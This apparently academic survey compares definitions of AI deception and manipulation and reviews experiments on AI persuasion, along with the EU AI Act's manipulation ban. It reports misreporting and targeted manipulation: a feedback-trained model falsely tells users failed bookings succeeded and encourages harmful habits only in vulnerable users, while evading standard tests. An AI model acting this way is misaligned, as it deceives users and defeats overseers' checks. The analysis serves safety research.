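An invented example shows how Tarsney's two definitions differ. Students who are renting flats for a year ask a chatbot to help them choose between two broadband plans, A and B. Under semi-ideal conditions, 45% of them would choose plan A and endorse that choice. Without a chatbot, 40% would choose plan A.

One group uses a pushy chatbot, which ends every message with "Shall I set up plan A for you?" Many students are tired by the tenth message and say yes. Another group uses an inaccurate chatbot, which tells them that plan A's price is guaranteed for two years, when the guarantee lasts only one. They believe it, but they will all move out before the first year ends, so the false claim doesn't affect their choice.

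| | Semi-ideal conditions | No chatbot | Pushy chatbot | Inaccurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose plan A | 45% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Believe in a two-year guarantee | 5% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The pushy chatbot raises the share of students choosing plan A from 5 points below the semi-ideal figure to 25 points above it. If the students' other beliefs about the plans haven't changed either, it manipulates them without deceiving them. The inaccurate chatbot only deceives them.

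The percentages alone don't prove that the pushy chatbot manipulates, because the definition is about individuals. If, out of 100 students, the 40 who would have chosen plan A anyway are all among the 45 who would endorse it, then the chatbot has moved 30 more students to plan A, and at most 5 of them would endorse the change. But the original 40 might all endorse plan B and the 30 who switched might all endorse plan A, in which case the chatbot has helped 30 people and harmed nobody. This is unlikely, but to rule it out, an evaluator would need to find out which students switched.

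Tarsney's test for manipulation depends only on whether people would endorse the choices they end up with, whereas Klenk's carelessness account depends on how the influencer chose the method. If the pushy chatbot had tired out only students who would endorse plan A, it would not be manipulative by Tarsney's definition. Irving's lie that kept Tonya away from her abusive former partner isn't manipulative by this definition either, assuming that she would endorse staying away. It is still deceptive, since it gives her a false belief about him. Many people would say that Irving manipulated her for her own good. Tarsney would presumably reply that a regulator's main concern is people who end up with choices they wouldn't endorse.

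Pressure causes more trouble for this definition. When Bruno's nagging is as bad for Ines as losing 25, refusing the policy leaves her worse off by 35 and buying it by 30. Under semi-ideal conditions she would know both the true risk of theft and that Bruno won't stop, so she would endorse buying the policy in her actual circumstances. By this definition, then, a chatbot that nagged her this much would not be manipulating her. Leaving the speaker's own effect on her circumstances out of the comparison would avoid this result, but it would also make a discount of 25 count as manipulation, because she would not endorse the purchase without it. We would have to leave out the harms a speaker imposes and keep the benefits, and we would need a baseline to tell them apart, as Nozick did to tell threats from offers.

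Tarsney's definitions also leave out feelings, because they define deception in terms of beliefs and manipulation in terms of choices. On his last evening with Mary, Paul played on her pity so that she would like him. This led her to no choice, so the definition of manipulation doesn't cover it. A standard for regulators can separate the two terms this way, though ordinary usage is less neat.

### Reading intention off behaviour

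The functional approach keeps intention in the definition but makes it something an outsider can test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that people stop trying to cause what will happen anyway. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were sure to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

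An evaluator can test whether a system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, one agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

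The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. By the test, its first answer was meant to get an ambulance to him. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if he mentioned an apple.

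One result is clearly wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model translated the instructions *in order that* the user would know how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The test needs a change that guarantees the outcome and affects nothing else, which is hard to achieve by adding words to a prompt.

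Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real chatbot meets these conditions exactly. Ward and colleagues accept that, under the test, a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions, and suggest that the test is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

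Intention in this sense also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good service. In one of their models, a recommender earns a reward whenever a user watches a video. It can show her videos she likes or addictive ones, and she will watch either. Under both policies the recommender intends her to watch, because it would have no reason to prefer the policy it follows if she were going to watch anyway. (It does not intend the viewing it gets credit for when she falls asleep with the app on, since it can't affect that.) Only the addictive policy is manipulative, so something besides intention has to explain the difference.

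### Deception through the target's decision

Ward had already worked on a formal definition of deception with Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
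3. S does not believe φ.

They define belief by behaviour too. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Their example is a simple war game. S is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. T wants to attack S only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. If a weak S retreats, T attacks, and S gets 1 point. If it defends, T doesn't attack, because T knows that most defenders are strong, and S gets 2 points, so a weak S defends.

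T counts as believing that S is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S intends T to hold back, because if T were never going to attack, a weak S would prefer to retreat and collect 3 points. S also doesn't believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold and S deceives T.

The definition makes the target's decision part of deception. Sahbane and colleagues begin with the usual idea of intentionally causing a false belief, but in their formal conditions S must cause a decision, and T must have the false belief, though S need not have caused it. Irving lied to Tonya about the pay, and she believed him but did Y anyway. He deceived her on the traditional definition but not on the formal one, because he failed to cause the decision he intended.

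Tonya may not have had the false belief. She would have done Y whatever X paid, so in this decision she doesn't act on any belief about the pay. The same is true of the students who used the inaccurate chatbot. They would have chosen the same plan with or without a two-year guarantee, so in a model that contains only this choice, they don't believe in the guarantee. An evaluator could add other decisions to the model, such as what the students would tell a friend. But the chatbot would then deceive them only if it intended one of those decisions.

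So inferring belief from behaviour partly blurs the line between steering belief and steering action. A tired student who says yes to plan A may look just like one who says yes because she believes in the guarantee. The definition can still distinguish them, because only the second would have answered differently if she had known that the guarantee lasts one year. But it can't represent a false belief that makes no difference to any decision in the model.

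The definition also has trouble with uncertainty. Suppose the risk of theft really is 4%, and Bruno tells Ines so. Refusing now costs her 40 on average, so she sensibly buys the policy for 30. She would also buy it if she observed that her bicycle was going to be stolen, but not if she observed that it wasn't. By the definition, she therefore believes that it *will* be stolen. This is usually false, Bruno doesn't believe it (or he wouldn't insure her), and he intends her to buy. So, by this definition, an honest seller deceives every customer whose bicycle is safe. The natural repair is to define belief by degrees of confidence and to require that S cause the false belief. The result would be closer to the traditional definition but harder to check from behaviour alone.

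The role of T's decision also matters for preventing deception. Sahbane and colleagues tested two remedies while training S in two small games. The first removed S's influence on T's decision during training, which necessarily prevents deception as they define it. This worked in the war game, but S learned nothing in the other game, where it could earn points only by influencing T's bet. The second, called shielding, checked each new policy and rejected it only if it was deceptive. With shielding, S learned the best honest policy in both games. The researchers present this as a proof of concept because the games have a single round and the check covers every possible situation.

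### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) describes four factors on which definitions of manipulation can depend, namely incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Under its own definition, which leaves out harm, a system is manipulative when it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly.

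A system has an *incentive* to influence people if it can increase its reward in training by changing them in some way. For example, a recommender rewarded for viewing time might start a user on a ten-part series that she will feel she has to finish. A system may have such an incentive but never learn to exploit it.

Carroll and colleagues add *intent* because otherwise a system that tried things at random and once hit on a harmful, hidden tactic would count as manipulative. They say that a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system, so a table of answers copied from a good planner could have intent too. Ward and colleagues object that it isn't clear what it means for a system to act "as if" it were planning, and offer their own test as a more precise alternative. Tarsney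 objects that a system's behaviour might push people consistently in one direction without fitting any coherent set of incentives.

*Covertness* depends on how aware people are of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone aware of an influence is persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. But a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager is neither persuaded nor coerced. Tarsney drops the covertness requirement because advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed a system changing their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

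To establish *harm*, an evaluator has to compare what happened to a user with what would have happened otherwise. That alternative could be a competitor's recommender, a feed in random order, or no platform at all. People will also disagree about whether a recommender harms a user if it changes her politics.

Leaving harm out of the definition, however, makes it harder to exclude beneficial programs. Carroll and colleagues argue against calling all intentional influence manipulative, using the example of programs that order maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a program has an incentive to change its students, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Without harm in the definition, the program avoids counting as manipulative only if its influence isn't covert. Few students know how it picks their exercises, so it would count as manipulative unless a general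 idea of its purpose is enough to count as awareness.

### Honest mistakes and strategic deception

The inaccurate chatbot may have taken the two-year guarantee from an out-of-date web page. A person who did that would have made an honest mistake, like Steffi when she told Paul there was no philosophy talk on Friday. By Tarsney's definition, the chatbot has deceived the students. A language model also deceives its readers whenever it "hallucinates", or confidently states something it has made up, and they believe it.

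Tarsney can reply that the students are equally misinformed either way, and that he set out to describe a stricter standard. He calls both of his definitions kinds of "misleadingness", and anyone who dislikes calling a mistake deceptive could use that word instead.

Whether a system intends to deceive still matters for predicting what it will do next. If someone corrects the web page, a chatbot that was merely wrong will probably give the right answer. A chatbot that gave the wrong answer to sell plan A may find another way to sell it. Tarsney allows in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive might have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances.

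Berger centres his criticism of behavioural definitions on this kind of case in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, an extended abstract for a 2026 conference. He argues that these definitions don't fit how people, including practitioners, use the term "strategic deception", and that they include simple forms of deception that are much less dangerous. They also give researchers who study the inside of a model almost no guidance on what to look for.

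His alternative uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", generalised versions of beliefs and desires. These are any internal states that together guide a system towards what it g-desires, given the situation it g-believes it is in. Even a thermostat has them, though with extremely limited content. A system strategically deceives someone if:

- its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from learning that it is false;
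- the system g-believes that it is false;
- the behaviour results from a g-desire that she believe it and a g-belief that this behaviour will make her believe it.

The inaccurate chatbot doesn't satisfy these conditions if it simply repeated an error. The conditions don't involve any decision by the target, unlike the formal definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, so a system could strategically deceive someone without aiming to influence what she does.

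Berger also criticises Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*. Dung's minimal condition for being capable of deception is that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He then uses five dimensions to describe the systems that meet this condition: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. According to Berger, Dung treats goals as useful descriptions for predicting behaviour and doesn't require them to directly help select actions. Dung could answer that his dimensions already separate crude deceivers from sophisticated ones, so the definition doesn't need to require sophistication.

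Tarsney argues instead that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. This is right about the danger to voters, but Berger's concept is still needed. Someone deciding whether to put a notice on a chatbot's answers needs to know their effect, while someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot with a bank account also needs to know whether it would mislead people on purpose. But if Berger's definition were the only one, nobody could call an answer deceptive before finding the required states inside the model, and harmful systems without those states would not count as deceptive.

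### Who decides what people would endorse

Tarsney's standard avoids judgements about what is true or good, but someone still has to decide which information is relevant, how to word and order it, and how much time is enough. A test that told patients only an operation's survival rate, or only its fatality rate, would build a framing effect into the standard that is supposed to detect framing effects. Evaluators could give both figures and vary the order. If people's conclusions still depended on the order, there would be no single belief or choice that they would endorse.

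Some people would reach bad conclusions even after seeing all the evidence. Suppose a man would still think a safe vaccine dangerous after weeks with all the public evidence. Under Tarsney's definition, a chatbot that convinces him it is safe has deceived him, even if it has told him only the truth. Tarsney's rejection of paternalism commits him to this odd verdict, because he trusts the judgement of developers or regulators less than the addressee's own. Definitions that mention false beliefs, such as those of Ward's group and Berger, avoid the verdict, but they need someone to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for the length of a price guarantee and much harder for a disputed political question.

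Applying the standard would also take thousands of working hours for a single model, Tarsney estimates. An evaluator would have to compare what people think or choose before they use a system, after they use it and under semi-ideal conditions, for many people and many questions. Companies can also easily make new variants of each model. Tarsney therefore suggests automating much of the work with "defensive systems", AI systems that add missing context to what other systems write. To help them, he proposes requiring AI-generated text to come with the name of the model, the prompt and the full original output. Somebody would still have to train the defensive systems, and Tarsney would want strong assurances of political neutrality before any government made them compulsory.

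### Blame without intention

Calling a person deceptive usually implies that she is to blame. If a statement can be deceptive without anyone intending anything, it isn't clear who, if anyone, is to blame. Tarsney mostly sets the question aside. He says that whether an AI system has mental states may affect whether it is blameworthy, but not whether its statements are deceptive in his sense.

Calling a system deceptive under this definition is then like calling a brake faulty. A brake can be dangerous without having done anything wrong, and whether the manufacturer is to blame depends on what it knew and what it should have checked. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that ascribing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of responsibility. Separating deception from blame seems reasonable, but it means we can no longer infer from a finding of deception that anyone has done wrong.

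### What each definition requires

| Definition | What the system must do or have | What must be true of the target | What the evaluator must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney, deception | Produce a statement | It tends to move her away from beliefs she would endorse | What she would believe with more information and time |
| Tarsney, manipulation | Produce a statement | It tends to move her away from choices she would endorse | What she would choose with more information and time |
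| Sahbane and colleagues, deception | Intend her decision, and not believe φ | She makes the decision and acts on a false belief | How both would act in other circumstances, and whether φ is false |
| Carroll and colleagues, manipulation | Act as if pursuing an incentive to change her | She isn't aware of how it is trying to change her | What training rewards, how reliably the system pursues it, and what she understands |
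| Dung, capacity for deception | Be able to produce false beliefs to achieve its goals | She can be misled | Whether the goals help to explain the behaviour |
| Berger, strategic deception | Have states that work like a belief that p is false and a desire that she believe p | She believes p, or doesn't learn that it is false | Which internal states produced the behaviour |

Bruno's sales tool, which kept a false countdown because it sold the most policies, meets some of these definitions but not all. By Tarsney's definitions, the countdown is both deceptive and manipulative, because it gives Ines a false belief about the deadline and gets her to buy a policy she wouldn't endorse buying. The tool probably meets the conditions of Sahbane and colleagues too, since it would have no reason to prefer the countdown if Ines were going to buy anyway, and it can't believe in the deadline when nothing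 in its behaviour responds to one. But it does not strategically deceive her in Berger's sense, because it tracks sales and has no state about what Ines believes.

If the plain page with the true risk had sold best, Tarsney would not object to it as long as its readers made choices they would endorse. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the tool might still be manipulative, because it would be pursuing sales by changing what visitors do, and few visitors would know that a program had picked the page for that reason.

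## Testing and regulating AI systems by what people believe or do

Tarsney's definitions require finding out what people would endorse, which is laborious. Experimenters have mostly measured whether people's stated views or actions change after they talk to a system, which is simpler. Either change shows that the system influenced them, but most of these experiments didn't collect the facts needed to tell whether it also deceived or manipulated them.

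### Persuading people better than debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, they tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

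One group of persuaders was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6. Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write like a debater, sending about 50 words after a minute and a half.

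Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. The number of claims a group of persuaders made was a good predictor of how far they moved people, better than the number of *accurate* claims. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the claims were false.

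The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and the AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person on average, and the AI about 21p more.

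Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among the people who answered a follow-up survey. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1 and could donate again, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

An AI that persuades more people than a world champion does isn't necessarily manipulating them. Rick, the honest charity worker, would still be using rational persuasion if he raised three times as much as his colleagues. The donation figures also don't show whether people gave because of the facts or because the AI made them ashamed not to. The researchers instructed the AI to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which sounds more like Rick's approach than a guilt trip, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that the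 AI persuaded people that way.

The false claims are more worrying. If someone believed one, she was misinformed, and that may count as deception on Tarsney's definition. But the experiment measured agreement with a policy, and a move from 40 to 55 might bring a person closer to or further from the view she would hold after reading all the evidence. The experiment didn't test which, because nobody gave participants all the evidence and asked them again.

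On Klenk's account, persuaders are manipulative if they don't care whether their claims reveal reasons. An AI instructed to argue for one side may well be manipulative in this sense, and so may a debater trying to win a cash prize. If both are, the experiment compared two kinds of manipulator.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. That would resemble the case of the doctor who confuses a patient by explaining every risk in full. However, attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect didn't fade faster than that of the debaters and other human persuaders.

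### Changing minds and getting people to act

An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that researchers can't measure changes in belief and infer changes in action, or the reverse. The researchers had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address.

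The conversations increased support for the petitions and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that raised support most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could draw on all the others.

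These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. They compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show that the people who signed had kept their old views. The second experiment also tested only eight strategies, which all raised signing by similar amounts, so a real relationship would be easy to miss.

Better evidence that the two effects differ is that they occurred mainly in different people. In additional analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among people who had.

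Suppose a woman has favoured nuclear disarmament for years but never acted on it. A chatbot asks her when she is going to sign, she says "now", and she signs. The chatbot has changed what she does, but perhaps none of her beliefs. It doesn't seem to have manipulated her, because she would very probably endorse signing if she thought about it for longer. If she had been putting it off against her own better judgement, the chatbot even helped her act on that judgement. The case would look different if the chatbot had told her that only a coward would leave the page without signing, but her signature would count the same in the results.

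So a researcher who measures only beliefs would miss most of what happened to this woman. Measuring only actions wouldn't distinguish her from somebody who signed because of a lie.

### Counting manipulative methods

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by looking at the method as well as the result. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. Google had already published some of the results in the model card, a document that describes a model when it is released.

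Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish *process* harm from *outcome* harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which they think is always harmful to some degree because it fails to respect the target's autonomy. (Gibert and Cohen would disagree.) Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt changes the target's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for her.

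In the experiments, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive them. A third group talked to the model with the same kind of goal but instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The table gives some of the results as percentages, calculated from the participant numbers that Akbulut and colleagues report. The rows about changing sides include only people who started on the other side.

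| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Changed to the other investment fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Changed to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up some of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

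The model changed people's views more than it changed what they did with money. The differences in donations and in supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements didn't exist. The researchers told the participants so afterwards, but until then they had deceived them on the traditional definition.)

The line between belief and behaviour is less clear than it looks in the table. Akbulut and colleagues count the investment result as a change of belief, but participants divided an imaginary sum between two funds, which is close to making a choice. The measures of behaviour also depend on the measures of belief. Participants in the policy experiments could donate only to a group that agreed with their final view, so anyone the model had persuaded was offered a group that supported the position it had argued for. In the investment experiments,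 participants staked the bonus on the plan they had chosen, so even someone who had ignored the model's advice could stake it.

To measure the process, the researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception, but only in the conversations about policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on an out-group with more. The model may have tried fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that those appeals backfire.

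The count also depends on how one defines the tactics. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, but an appeal to guilt only has to make someone feel that she has done wrong, even if she has. Mike would therefore be using a manipulative tactic when he makes Janice feel guilty about money she really did embezzle. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, but plain factual lies aren't among the eight tactics, so a model that misstated what a policy would cost could mislead every participant without raising the count.

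The researchers used another language model to find the tactics. It agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a harder set it agreed only 57% of the time with the labels given by two people without special training. Some of this disagreement may come from the model's mistakes, but people don't agree very well about such cases either.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people the model manipulated from people it persuaded with good arguments. It also doesn't show whether anyone was worse off. A participant who moved her imaginary money into the riskier fund may have made a mistake, or she may have understood the funds better after a conversation than others did after reading six cards.

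### Choices that leave someone worse off

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants an imaginary person's problem and four ways of dealing with it. One option was the best for that person and the other three were harmful. In a shopping problem, for example, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the person's budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it expensive later. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

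All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative one had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. A third assistant had the manipulative assistant's instructions and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

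In the problems about emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend, 42.3% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after one with the neutral assistant. The figure for the third assistant, which had the list of strategies, was about the same, at 41.5%. The effect was also large in the shopping problems, although the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. The abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, and the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%.

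Sabour and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence in the service of hidden aims, and their manipulative assistants had hidden aims. Most participants found them helpful. The researchers didn't ask whether participants had noticed an ulterior motive, but some volunteered that they had, including 28.9% of those who discussed shopping with the assistant that had the list of strategies. If manipulation must be covert, it isn't clear whether those conversations count.

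This experiment comes closer than the others to Tarsney's question of whether people choose something they wouldn't endorse. In the shopping problems, the imaginary person's own budget and requirements make some options worse for her. The emotional problems are less clear because the researchers relied on psychological findings, for example that making a plan is better for people than venting. Some participants might disagree after careful thought, and Tarsney's definition would go by their view. The participants were also rating options for someone else's life, and they may be more careful with their own.

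If manipulation depends on being hidden, revealing it should help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a test of this idea in which 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics and the AI's incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than the other participants' beliefs did.

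People who saw the warnings still changed their beliefs a little. If manipulation has to be covert and the warnings made everything plain, manipulation can't explain that remaining change, even though the AI used the same tactics. Klenk would say that the AI was still manipulating them, only less successfully. Researchers also need to check whether warnings lead people to reject sound arguments along with manipulative ones. If so, people's beliefs would change less without their reasoning any better. A smaller change in belief also doesn't show what people would have decided to do.

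### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In the experiments by Akbulut's and Sabour's groups, the researchers gave the AI a hidden goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model could become manipulative without such an instruction. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, to get approval from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and was trained to make approved responses more likely.

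In one task, the model tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking fails. The user can't see this, and she tends to give a thumbs down if the model mentions an error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had gone through. It also learned to suggest that perhaps they shouldn't travel, for example because of the weather. The lie gives the user a false belief, while the suggestion steers her away from a choice. The training rewarded both only because they got more approval than the truth.

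Nobody told the model to lie. Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected trouble, but a company could create the same incentives just by trying to please its customers. The training kept false confirmations because they earned approval, much as Bruno's sales tool kept a false countdown because it sold insurance. A developer who now trains a model this way without checking for such effects could hardly call them unforeseeable, so the suggestion that negligence is enough would apply.

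It is harder to say whether the trained model intended anything. It fits Carroll's definition fairly well, since the training rewards it for influencing users and it does so reliably and covertly. Berger's definition is stricter and requires an internal state that works like a desire for the user to believe something false. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it, some of the reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A person who reasoned like that might be a little like Manne's Joan, who doesn't admit to herself what her gifts are for. But a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

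In another task, a kind of therapy conversation, the researchers divided the simulated users into a vulnerable group, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and a group who made their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

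Behaviour like this is difficult to find by testing. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who tried the chatbot on 50 users picked at random would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including no vulnerable users, and the chatbot would look harmless. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no increase. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training to remove the behaviour, the model did better on safety tests but kept much of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

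This experiment involved only simulated users, so it did not measure people's beliefs or choices. Another language model judged whether responses were lies or encouragement, and the simulated users had no interests that a bad choice could harm. The experiment shows how training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody designed, but not how well that behaviour would work on people.

### What the European Parliament proposed to ban

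The European Union's AI Act has rules against manipulation in Article 5. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss the wording that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. That was a proposal, and the law that the EU passed in 2024 is what companies have to obey. But the proposal is a good example of how to define manipulation for legal purposes, because it breaks it down into separate conditions:

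1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective *or* the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
3. This happens because the techniques appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision.
4. She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
5. The result is significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or at least a likelihood of it.

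The second and fourth conditions are about action, so a false belief matters only if it leads to a decision. The chatbot that misinformed students about a price guarantee would not break this rule, because it didn't change which plan they chose. Parliament's text lists deceptive techniques next to manipulative ones, but treats both as ways of distorting behaviour. A ban on deception itself would have to cover causing a false belief, even when the belief doesn't affect a decision.

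The text is less clear about intention. "Objective or effect" means that nobody has to intend the distortion. But "purposefully" suggests that somebody must at least have chosen the technique on purpose. It is unclear who that must be, and whether the word applies to deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones. If it applies to both, Bruno could argue that he never chose the false countdown and that his software has no purposes.

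Franklin and his co-authors suggest addressing this problem with the behavioural definition of intent that Carroll's group proposed. Under that definition, Bruno's tool might have a purpose of its own. A court might not accept this, since Bruno, not the tool, would have to pay the fine.

Even if Bruno lost that argument, the last condition, significant harm, would probably not be met. Ines pays 30 for insurance that is worth 10 to her, so the countdown leaves her 20 worse off on average, which is hardly significant. The text also mentions harm to groups. If 100,000 people bought the same policy, they would lose 2 million between them, but it is unclear from the wording whether many small losses add up to a significant one.

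A chatbot that nagged Ines until she bought the policy would be easier to defend, because she would know the price, the true risk of theft and exactly what the chatbot was doing. It would be hard to argue that the nagging had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Parliament's wording suits trickery but fits open pressure poorly, even though pressure is the kind of manipulation that most clearly aims at changing what people do.

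Parliament's text also banned exploiting the vulnerabilities of a person or group. This ban doesn't require deception or any other special technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It seems to fit the therapy chatbot that encouraged only its most dependent users well, and "objective or effect" would again cover a developer who had not intended this.

### Vague terms and slow harms

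Franklin and colleagues complain that the text leaves important terms undefined. For instance, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities mentions "personality traits", but psychologists have competing lists of these. Suggestibility, which would be very useful to a manipulator, is not among the five traits on the best-known list. Franklin and colleagues would instead protect all fairly stable psychological characteristics.

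In the narrow sense of "subliminal", the target doesn't perceive the stimulus at all. Franklin and colleagues prefer a broader sense, in which an influence is subliminal if the target is likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions and values. This would cover much more of what AI systems can do. It would also cover a surgeon who mentions only an operation's survival rate, if the patient doesn't realise that the wording affects her. The law would then have to rely almost entirely on the conditions about distorted behaviour and harm to separate illegal influence from ordinary conversation.

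They also propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular, because the ban uses the idea of an informed decision to determine which manipulative techniques are illegal.

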